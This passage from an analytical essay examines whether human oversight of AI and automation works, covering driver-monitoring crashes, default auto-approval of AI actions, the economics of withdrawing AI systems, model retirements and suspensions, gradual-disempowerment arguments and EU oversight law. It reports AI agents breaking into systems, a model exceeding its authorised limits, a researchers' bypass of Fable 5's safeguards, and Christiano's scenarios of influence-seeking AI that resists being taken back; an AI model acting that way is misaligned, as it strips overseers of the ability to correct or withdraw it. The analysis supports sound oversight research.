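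Cameras that monitor drivers also have gaps, as two American crashes in 2024 showed. In each, a Ford using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Three people in other vehicles died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reported in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that Ford's camera system restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert. The system also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

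The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation played a part in both crashes. The driver in Philadelphia was also impaired by alcohol and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and Ford pointed to the alcohol in its reply, as Shepardson reports.

American regulation still leaves most of this to carmakers. At the end of March 2026, federal law set no performance requirements for driver monitoring and, as NTSB (2026) notes, didn't require these systems to record crash data. Drivers of the Fords could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the speed control up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB asked for federal standards on all of these points. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which has the power to set them, said it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations open. The stricter tests come from Euro NCAP,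 a European safety-rating programme, and IIHS, but a carmaker can sell a car that does badly in either.

### Who picks the default

AI companies increasingly decide how closely their users must watch the AI, much as a carmaker decides how closely a driver must watch the car. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and small-team subscriptions. An automated check would review Claude's actions, so users would not be asked to approve each one.

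Users can still choose otherwise, but many people never change a default. When Anthropic made the same switch in its coding tool in August, new sessions changed automatically for anyone who hadn't chosen a setting. Those who had chosen another default might get a single prompt asking whether to switch. Large organisations got more time. Unlike private users, they have administrators whose job is to decide on such changes, and in the October change, too, those administrators receive an e-mail before the new default applies.

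The change may well make users safer. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so the prompts gave most of them little protection. A good default also protects people who would never have opened the settings. But the data Anthropic published with the decision are about coding, where the worst actions include deleting a database or leaking a password. They don't show how well the check works when Claude books a trip or answers personal e-mail. An automated check can recognise a destructive command more easily than a message the user will later regret.

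### Providers, competition and the law

The best reply to the worry about private use is that providers can oversee the AI too. They can count cases of reality distortion across 1.5 million conversations, which no individual user could do. OpenAI could also replace a bad model in about a day for 500 million weekly users (the figure given in its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). A public library or a newspaper is far less able to find and fix its mistakes.

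Providers have to look for problems in private use to notice them. OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that develop over time. Even its study of disempowerment examined each conversation separately. Similarly, Ford's cars sent data back to the company, but the data didn't include whether an airbag had gone off. To notice that someone's beliefs have drifted over six months, a provider would have to follow that person's private conversations for six months, which many users would reasonably refuse.

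Consumers can also leave, which gives companies a reason to fix faults that users notice and dislike, such as slow answers or broken code. Companies have less reason to fix faults that users enjoy. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that adopts such a design may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

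The law has begun to cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

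California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing those users sexually explicit images.

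There is little evidence yet on whether these rules work. California's operators don't have to file their first annual reports, which will include the number of crisis referrals, until July 2027. That number could rise because chatbots detect distress better or because more users are in distress. The driving studies give some reason to doubt that the reminders will work, since a person can dismiss a notice on a screen as easily as a driver can nudge a wheel. The crisis protocols look more promising because they require the operator to act and don't depend on the user's attention.

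Both laws focus on acute danger and on people who mistake a chatbot for a human. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues describe knew they were talking to an AI and asked for its verdict anyway. California also lets people injured by a breach of its law sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation, but they first have to realise that the breach injured them.

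## Does dependence make an AI system harder to restrict or withdraw?

An overseer who notices a fault still has to act on it, which may mean restricting or switching off an AI system that people use every day. The fifth step of the argument is that dependence increases what users, firms or a society lose when that happens. Companies and governments have stopped several AI systems since 2025, some within days. But most were new, unreleased or easy to replace, so these cases are weak evidence about systems that people can't do without.

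### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they learn the effects from wide use, change has become slow and expensive.

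An established technology can be hard to change even when better ones exist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes this to the money people have already spent, the routines they have built and their need to stay compatible with one another. People can still replace an entrenched technology. Before the Civil War, for example, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges (the distance between the rails), and the Union's victory sped up the move to a single standard.

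AI software is easier to change than railway track, because a developer can alter a model for all its users overnight. It is harder to reverse the changes people have made to their work in order to use the model.

### How sure should an overseer be before switching a system off?

Suppose a company suspects that its AI system has a serious flaw. If the flaw is real, leaving the system on will harm its users, and withdrawing it will cost them something whether the flaw is real or not. Withdrawal is justified when

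probability that the flaw is real × harm per user × users > withdrawal cost per user × users

The number of users appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

probability that the flaw is real > withdrawal cost per user ÷ harm per user

If the flaw would cost each user $1,000 and withdrawal would cost each user $20, the company should withdraw the system once it thinks the flaw is more than 2% likely to be real. If withdrawal would cost each user $400, the threshold is 40%.

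Withdrawing a system with a billion users is therefore no harder to justify than withdrawing one with a thousand, as long as the users are alike. More people would lose the system, but the flaw would also harm more people. The threshold for withdrawal rises when each user would lose more. That loss is the difference between what the system is worth to a user and what their best alternative is worth. It can grow because the system gets better, which is a good reason to keep it, or because the alternative gets worse.

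In the example below, the system never improves and is worth $420 to each user throughout. At launch, the old way of working is worth $400. Two years later, the firm has let its experienced staff go, and the old way is worth only $20.

| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI system | $420 | $420 |
| Value of the best alternative | $400 | $20 |
| Withdrawal cost | $20 | $400 |
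| Probability needed to justify withdrawal | 2% | 40% |
| Probability that the flaw is real, on the evidence so far | 1% | 30% |

This example illustrates Collingridge's dilemma with numbers. At launch the evidence is too weak to justify withdrawal, and two years later it is much stronger but still not enough. The overseer makes the right choice both times, yet each user faces an expected loss of $300 (30% of $1,000). If the firm had maintained the old way of working, users could have avoided that loss for $20.

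The formula counts only users' losses, but a company also considers its own. Suppose withdrawal would lose the company $10 of profit per user, and the company would pay for 5% of any harm, or $50 per user. Withdrawal is then in the company's own interest only when the chance of harm is above 20% (10 ÷ 50). That is too late for users who can easily switch, whose threshold is 2%, and too early for users who can't, whose threshold is 40%.

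An overseer can often restrict part of a system instead of withdrawing all of it. If a flaw would cause $1,000 of harm per user, and switching off one feature costs each user $20 but prevents 90% of that harm, switching it off is worthwhile when the probability that the flaw is real exceeds about 2.2% (20 ÷ 900). Withdrawing the rest of the system would cost each user another $380 and prevent at most another $100 of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the flaw were certain. Dependence is less of an obstacle when the developer has built the system so that overseers can switch off its parts separately.

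### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers asked for it back that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

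OpenAI announced its second retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI had also used the complaints to improve the personality of two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users more control over tone. In terms of the analytical model, OpenAI lowered the withdrawal cost by improving the alternative before it tried again.

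This case shows that users can force a company to undo a withdrawal, but it doesn't show that they can stop one made for safety. OpenAI didn't present either retirement as a response to a dangerous fault. It did withdraw a faulty update in April 2025, which had made the model too flattering, and restored the previous version within days. Users lost very little from that withdrawal because the previous version was a nearly perfect substitute.

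The 0.1% figure probably makes dependence look rarer than it was, because it seems to include people without a subscription, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. An average can also hide large losses for a few people. If one user in 1,000 loses $1,000 and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is $1. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were attached enough to build their own replacements. The withdrawal was also incomplete, because software developers could still use the model in their own products through OpenAI's API.

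### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls on 12 June that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

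The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and rival models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that finding, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

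By the standards of the model, withdrawing Fable 5 caused little disruption, because it had been available for only three days and hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it. Older Claude models stayed available throughout, according to a blog post by Remote OpenClaw (2026). When a withdrawal causes little disruption, even weak evidence of serious harm can justify it. But if Anthropic was right that other AI models were just as capable of the reported behaviour, the suspension could prevent little harm, and stronger evidence would be needed to justify it. It therefore isn't clear whether the suspension was justified, but dependence did little to prevent it.

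The case also shows that a narrow restriction can become broad. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't exclude only them. If the same order had applied to a model that hospitals had relied on for two years, American hospitals would have lost it along with everyone else. Even after this short suspension, McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal, because of new safeguards and changes to access.

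Outages are a less precise test of dependence. They cut off everyone at once, including the people who rely on the system most. But users usually expect the service to return within hours and can postpone some work, so an outage can make permanent withdrawal seem less disruptive than it would be. It can also make a planned withdrawal seem more disruptive, because nobody has time to prepare for an outage, whereas GPT-4o's remaining users had 15 days' notice of its final retirement.

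### The pauses of 2026

Several of the most prominent halts to AI work in 2026 involved AI that the public didn't yet rely on. In August, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

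OpenAI announced a further pause in September, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters.

These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, while their rivals were also building new models. They are evidence that a company will sometimes stop when it finds a fault. But no customer had GPT-6.1 Astra, so none had to give it up. A harder test would be finding the same fault in a model that a hundred million people already paid to use.

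### Replacing one model with another

The best argument against the fifth step is that AI companies often replace their models. GPT-5 launched in August 2025, and by mid-March 2026 ChatGPT no longer offered it or its successor, GPT-5.1, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records. Large organisations can keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A firm that has to change models every few months gets regular practice at it, which nobody gets at replacing a railway, and that practice should keep the cost of changing low.

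Companies often replace their AI models, which shows that customers can do without a particular model, but not that they can do without AI. When a newer model from the same company takes over, the service keeps running and staff don't have to remember how they worked before they had AI. If all recent models share a flaw, as they might share a tendency to flatter users, customers need something other than another recent model.

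Rival models can also share flaws. Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 exploit covered models from OpenAI and from Kimi's developer, and all of them could reproduce it. Such similar rivals make withdrawal cheaper, because customers have somewhere to go, but also less useful, because the same danger may be waiting for them there. If some of the harm follows users to the substitute, the threshold becomes

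withdrawal cost ÷ (harm × share of the harm that withdrawal prevents)

If withdrawal costs $20, the harm is $1,000 and the substitute is free of the flaw, the threshold is 2%. If the substitute would still cause 90% of the harm, withdrawal prevents only $100 of it and the threshold rises to 20%. An overseer would then do better to restrict all the affected systems together, but that removes the close substitutes and makes withdrawal expensive again.

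Having several suppliers also protects a firm less than it seems to if those suppliers depend on the same companies. Anthropic, for example, sells its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that runs its main model and its backup on the same cloud could lose both if that cloud fails.

Regulators can require firms to prepare to leave a supplier, and some financial regulators already do. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its rules for outside computing services that support critical or important functions can apply to an AI model supplied over the internet. Firms must maintain tested exit plans for these services and identify alternatives. Before signing a contract, they must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

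An exit plan may not be worth the money to the firm that pays for it. Suppose a plan costs $30 per user and would lower the withdrawal cost from $400 to $100. A firm that sees a 5% chance of having to withdraw expects to save $15 (5% of $300), so it won't pay for the plan. But the plan also lowers the threshold for withdrawing from 40% to 10%. In the earlier example, where the flaw was 30% likely to be real, users could then leave for $100 instead of accepting an expected loss of $300. If those users are the firm's customers, the firm may ignore their losses, so a regulator might have to require the plan.

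Exit plans work best when firms leave a supplier one at a time. If every bank plans to switch to the same rival, and all the banks have to leave their current supplier in the same week, the rival may not have the computing capacity to take them. Plans that pass individual tests can still fail when used together, so a regulator has to review them across the whole industry.

### Could a whole society become unable to go back?

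Some researchers worry less about any one product than about society handing so much work to AI that it can't take the work back. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways this could go wrong.

In the first, AI becomes much better at meeting goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. A police force, for example, can use it to reduce reported crime without preventing crime. For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complex for them to fix, even though many people feel that something has gone wrong. Some countries may slow down, but Christiano expects them to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

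In the second, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. During a war or natural disaster, many of them might fail or stop cooperating at once, after people had become unable to manage without them. Christiano thinks people could guard against this by reducing their dependence in advance, but notes that this "might itself be very expensive". He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. In that case, competent everyday oversight would worsen Collingridge's information problem.

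In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people who had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. These people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Without an alternative, people would lose a great deal by withdrawing the AI workers. The AI workers' power is the worse problem because it would make withdrawal impossible.

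*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they respond to what people buy and how they vote, and partly because they need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content and productive. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments living on taxes from AI companies would behave similarly.

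They also describe how the alternatives to AI could disappear early. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it before AI can do it well. In the earlier table, this would lower the value of the old way of working while the AI system was still no better than at launch.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get around it. A restriction is therefore harder to justify and enforce when withdrawing the AI system would sacrifice a lot. A country that accepts the sacrifice may fall behind countries that don't.

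*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, presented as rough notes, raises several objections. People would still own companies and other capital, so they would have an income even if nobody earned wages, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The paper accepts that power might end up with a small number of owners and officials, but argues that they would have strong reasons to keep it and could ask reliable AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. On this view, it is unlikely that everyone would lose control unless the AI systems were pursuing goals of their own.

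That is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But everyone outside the small group of owners and officials would still depend on AI systems they couldn't restrict.

The same notes suggest that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. Collingridge's dilemma directly challenges the first point, because by the time people understand a problem better, it may be too difficult to fix. On the second, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists delegating the problem to future AI among the common ways researchers avoid the argument. Help from AI would be valuable, but people would first have to know that they could trust it.

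Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that becomes dependent on AI with little resistance. People have organised against technologies that threatened their living, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. But Jedlička also expects dependence to create defenders of AI, such as workers and firms whose income comes from it. The machine breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, so resistance does not guarantee that a society can reverse its dependence.

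*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep political power, including the ability to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will have less reason to care about election results, though not that elections will disappear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for instance, can't fly the plane but chooses where to go. That choice protects passengers because they can refuse to board, but dependence on AI would make it harder for people to refuse to use it.

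AI systems also depend on people for electricity and chips, which gives people some leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this leverage fades as AI becomes able to supply itself. Giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, as some have proposed, would then protect people only while AI gained more from trading with them than from taking what they have. The paper suggests that controlling chips and data centres would preserve some of that leverage.

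None of this describes the present. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests that most firms could probably still go back to working without AI, so keeping alternatives in working order is cheap now. Controlling data centres would let a government switch AI off, but it wouldn't reduce what people would lose.

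## Do laws that require human oversight produce it?

People who use AI often don't suffer all the harm its mistakes cause, so they may check it less than everyone else would like. A law can require them to check. The European Union has passed a detailed one, but its main duties on human oversight don't apply until December 2027. Experience with older rules, and with government algorithms that had human reviewers, suggests that requiring a reviewer is much easier than giving that reviewer the time, authority and information to correct the machine.

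### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

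- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- bring the system to a safe stop.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most obvious uses of the technology.

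The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the authorities. The article makes no exception for systems that would be expensive to do without.

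These duties cover two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions quite well, since an overseer who meets them has the power to intervene and knows enough to do so. They do less to keep overseers attentive, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The two articles also don't require overseers to want to find faults, which would be hard to enforce.

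Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but deployers decide how many cases each overseer reviews in a day. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, though the text doesn't specify this.

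### Sixteen months' delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards for how companies should comply weren't ready.

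The Omnibus also affects systems already in use. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that reaches the market before December 2027 falls under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A private company could buy a hiring system in 2026, leave it largely unchanged and use it for years without these duties. Its staff would have had more time than users of newer systems to get used to the system and stop questioning it. Developers update AI often, so many systems may lose the exemption, depending on which updates count as substantial.

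### How much human involvement is enough?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a longer track record, having applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If a bank's software rejects 500 loan applications and a clerk clicks to confirm each one, the bank can claim that a person made the decisions. In guidance that Green quotes, European data protection regulators have tried to close the loophole by requiring human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator adds that Article 22 still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps a decision.

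In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA doesn't grant or refuse loans itself, but the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the article just by having an employee at the end of the process, though it can still argue about what "strongly" means. *Better together*, a paper on fairness in the AI Act, cites the ruling for linking fairness with human intervention.

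The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes a similar approach in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself. The paper offers practical advice and expressly avoids legal interpretation.

American states have also tried to define real review. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026 and give businesses until January 2027 to comply, are more specific. A reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. If a business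 can show that its reviewers meet this test, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions. This encourages businesses to provide real review, but it may also encourage them to document review that barely happens.

### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Oversight here means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a decision, which is narrower than the usual sense. The policies took three approaches:

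| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A token reviewer may be enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the machine in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

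Human overseers have failed both by deferring to algorithms and by overriding them. In London, police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

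Harmful overrides matter for any measure of oversight, because the catch rate leaves out the right decisions that a reviewer turns into wrong ones. If all errors do equal harm, review reduces the harm only when

fault rate × share of faults corrected > (1 − fault rate) × share of right decisions spoiled

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones. That removes eight errors. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct decisions, they add about ten errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 22. To reduce the total, the reviewer has to wrongly change fewer than one in about 120 correct decisions. If the system improves until only two decisions in 1,000 are wrong, that rate has to be below one in about 1,250. A reviewer whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the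 system improves.

Green's second objection is that a reviewer who can't do the job makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges to recognise when the score was wrong.

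Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at Oxford, gave some support for this worry on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He said that empirical studies find people trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human isn't effective. Oversight that exists only on paper could then be worse than none, because it encourages people to use a system they would otherwise have doubted.

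Green concludes that if an authority doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. That is convincing for a very bad algorithm but less so for one that is right 98% of the time, because a reviewer who corrects some of the remaining errors and spoils few right decisions improves the outcome. One of Green's sources found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the rest of the evidence is about predictions that a reviewer can't check on the spot, such as whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. But a benefits officer can often look up whether the software used the right income.

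### When the reviewer takes the blame

An organisation that installs a powerless reviewer also gains someone to blame. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a human responsible for what an automated system did, though that person had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

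Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The chief also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, so only four of every 100 matches were right. Even a careful officer who accepted those four and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would have pursued about ten innocent people. The investigation may well have been sloppy, but the people who bought the system had given their officers a task that even good investigators would often fail.

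Sterz and colleagues hold overseers responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented. The AI Act comes closer to this standard than the Detroit police did, because it places its duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the employee who oversees the system. An employer could still discipline that employee, who would then need evidence that nobody could have done the job properly, such as records of how many cases the employee had to review.

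### Professionals with permission to override

Oversight can also fail when reviewers do intervene. In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, professionals often overrode AI advice but still didn't prevent its discriminatory effects. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played job and loan applicants. Each added up as many sets of numbers as possible in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay.

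The researchers trained AI models to use personal details to predict who would do well. The "generic" models included gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to get recommendations from a fair AI, 477 to get them from a generic AI, and 460 to decide alone. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. Those with an AI knew which kind it was, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

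The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than if they had tossed a coin. But the advice still changed the overall result:

| Professionals decided | Effect of gender on their choices |
|---|---|
| Alone | Favoured women |
| With the fair AI | No clear preference |
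| With the generic AI | Favoured men |

The fair AI didn't reduce bias over nationality. Professionals also overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. If they are right, making reviewers more sceptical wouldn't have solved the problem, since these professionals already rejected much of the advice. The discrimination came from a small influence spread over more than 5,700 choices. A reviewer who saw 12 pairs could have given a respectable reason for each choice without noticing the pattern. Finding it required comparing the groups, which is work for the employer or a regulator.

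The professionals had permission to override the AI, but nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination or trained them to do so. Most of them would also have earned more by following either AI fully than they did with their own choices, so those who resisted the generic AI acted against their financial interest. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that permission to override isn't enough, but weaker evidence about trained overseers with a clear task.

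Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that the task would need to be very clear. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and asked for more guidance on when to override an AI. The centre concluded that policy should shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

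### How review becomes a signature

The EDPS collected cases in which reviewers existed but could do little. Some of the systems weren't AI, but their reviewers were in the same position as people who review AI.

Lack of time is the simplest cause. Large technology companies hire subcontractors to check posts that software has flagged as harmful, and the moderators must judge each one within seconds. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and produced debt notices where the two differed. Between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking these notices. Investigations found that many staff processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and gave less weight to their accuracy.

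Sometimes reviewers have the time to check a decision but not the authority to change it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared questions from their superiors. An organisation can also remove this authority without forbidding changes, if staff expect trouble for overriding a machine that turns out to be right.

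The Polish advisers also lacked information. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person being advised. In the Basque Country, police and judges received scores for the risk of severe violence by a partner, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them.

Asking the system to explain itself can weaken oversight, because a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment, which the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments based on short case summaries. Their accuracy fell significantly when an AI gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

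Finally, an organisation can satisfy its auditors with records that are little evidence of the quality of the review. Laux gave the example of an employer that hands its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to confirm that it has instructed the overseer. He said the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions worked.

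Records of decisions are also hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may have examined each case and agreed. Some regulators warn in their guidance that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as automated. High agreement is a sensible reason to look more closely, but setting a target for disagreement would be dangerous because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random. At a 2% fault rate, most of those changes would make a right decision wrong.

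### What a legal duty can add

These failures don't show that the duty is useless. Without it, many organisations may never appoint an overseer, just as most of the AI-using small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on AI use. Article 26 requires a deployer to choose someone, train them and give them authority. If the deployer doesn't, a regulator can act before anyone has proved that the system did harm.

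The duty also produces evidence. After a wrongful rejection, an authority could use the logs and staffing records to work out how many cases each overseer handled in a day and how often anyone intervened. If an overseer handled a case every 20 seconds, the employer can't plausibly blame them for the mistake. These records can help a careless company look compliant, but they can also help to show that it wasn't if somebody examines them.

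A law can also demand proof that oversight works. Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test this, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well overseers perform.

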